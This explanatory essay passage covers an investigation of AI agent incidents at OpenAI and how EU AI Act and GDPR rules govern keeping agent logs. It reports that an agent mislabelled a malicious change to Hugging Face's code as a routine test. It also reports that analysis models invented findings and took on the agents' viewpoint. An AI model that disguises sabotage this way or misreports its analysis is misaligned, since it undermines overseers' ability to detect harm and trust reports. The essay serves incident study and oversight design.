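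Some of the mistakes took a while to notice. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the analysis did not make clear that the label was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

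Having a model read the records can protect privacy, since people see only the passages it selects. But investigators then depend on the model to select the right passages. A model from another company would be less likely to share the suspected agents' blind spots, though using it would expose the records to that company.

The incident also posed less of a privacy problem than one in a hospital would. The agents were taking tests, and OpenAI says no customer data was affected, so most of the secrets in the records were OpenAI's own. In a hospital, the same arrangement would have exposed complete medical records to three outsiders and a commercial language model.

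The access was also voluntary. The investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal or contractual right to the records would have less reason to worry about whether companies will invite them in the future.

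### Laws that require logs and laws that limit them

European law requires logs for some AI systems, but data protection rules can limit how long they are kept. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, especially one on data protection, requires otherwise. Article 21 gives authorities access to a provider's logs on a "reasoned request", which is a simple form of staged access.

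These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. An assistant that only schedules meetings would probably not count as high-risk.

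The General Data Protection Regulation already applies. Its Article 5 requires data minimisation and forbids keeping personal data in a form that identifies people for longer than the stated purpose requires. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's logs may count as personal data, for example if the agent has access to files that identify people. These limits still apply if the hospital encrypts the data, because anyone who recovers the key can identify the patients.

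The two laws can be reconciled. The AI Act describes what the logs must make possible, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system works. For most systems, it does not require a readable copy of every message. The hospital could therefore keep a readable log of events and encrypt the stored messages, although it would still have to justify storing them.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between the first post on a message board and the alert that led to the discovery. Keeping logs for six months would have preserved the early history, which a 72-hour limit would have erased. Some harm takes longer to appear, and Chan and colleagues suggest that logs may have to be kept long after the agents themselves are gone. The more sensitive the messages are, the harder it is to justify keeping them that long in case they are needed.

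A ledger that nobody can edit also seems to conflict with a duty to delete. The hospital can avoid most of the problem by putting only fingerprints on the ledger and keeping the encrypted messages elsewhere. When the storage period ends, it deletes the messages and the holders delete their key shares. Once three of the five have done so, the other two cannot recover the key to decrypt any copy of the messages that someone has kept. An alarm would suspend deletion for the negotiations it concerned, but a regulator who became suspicious of an older case would find only its fingerprints.
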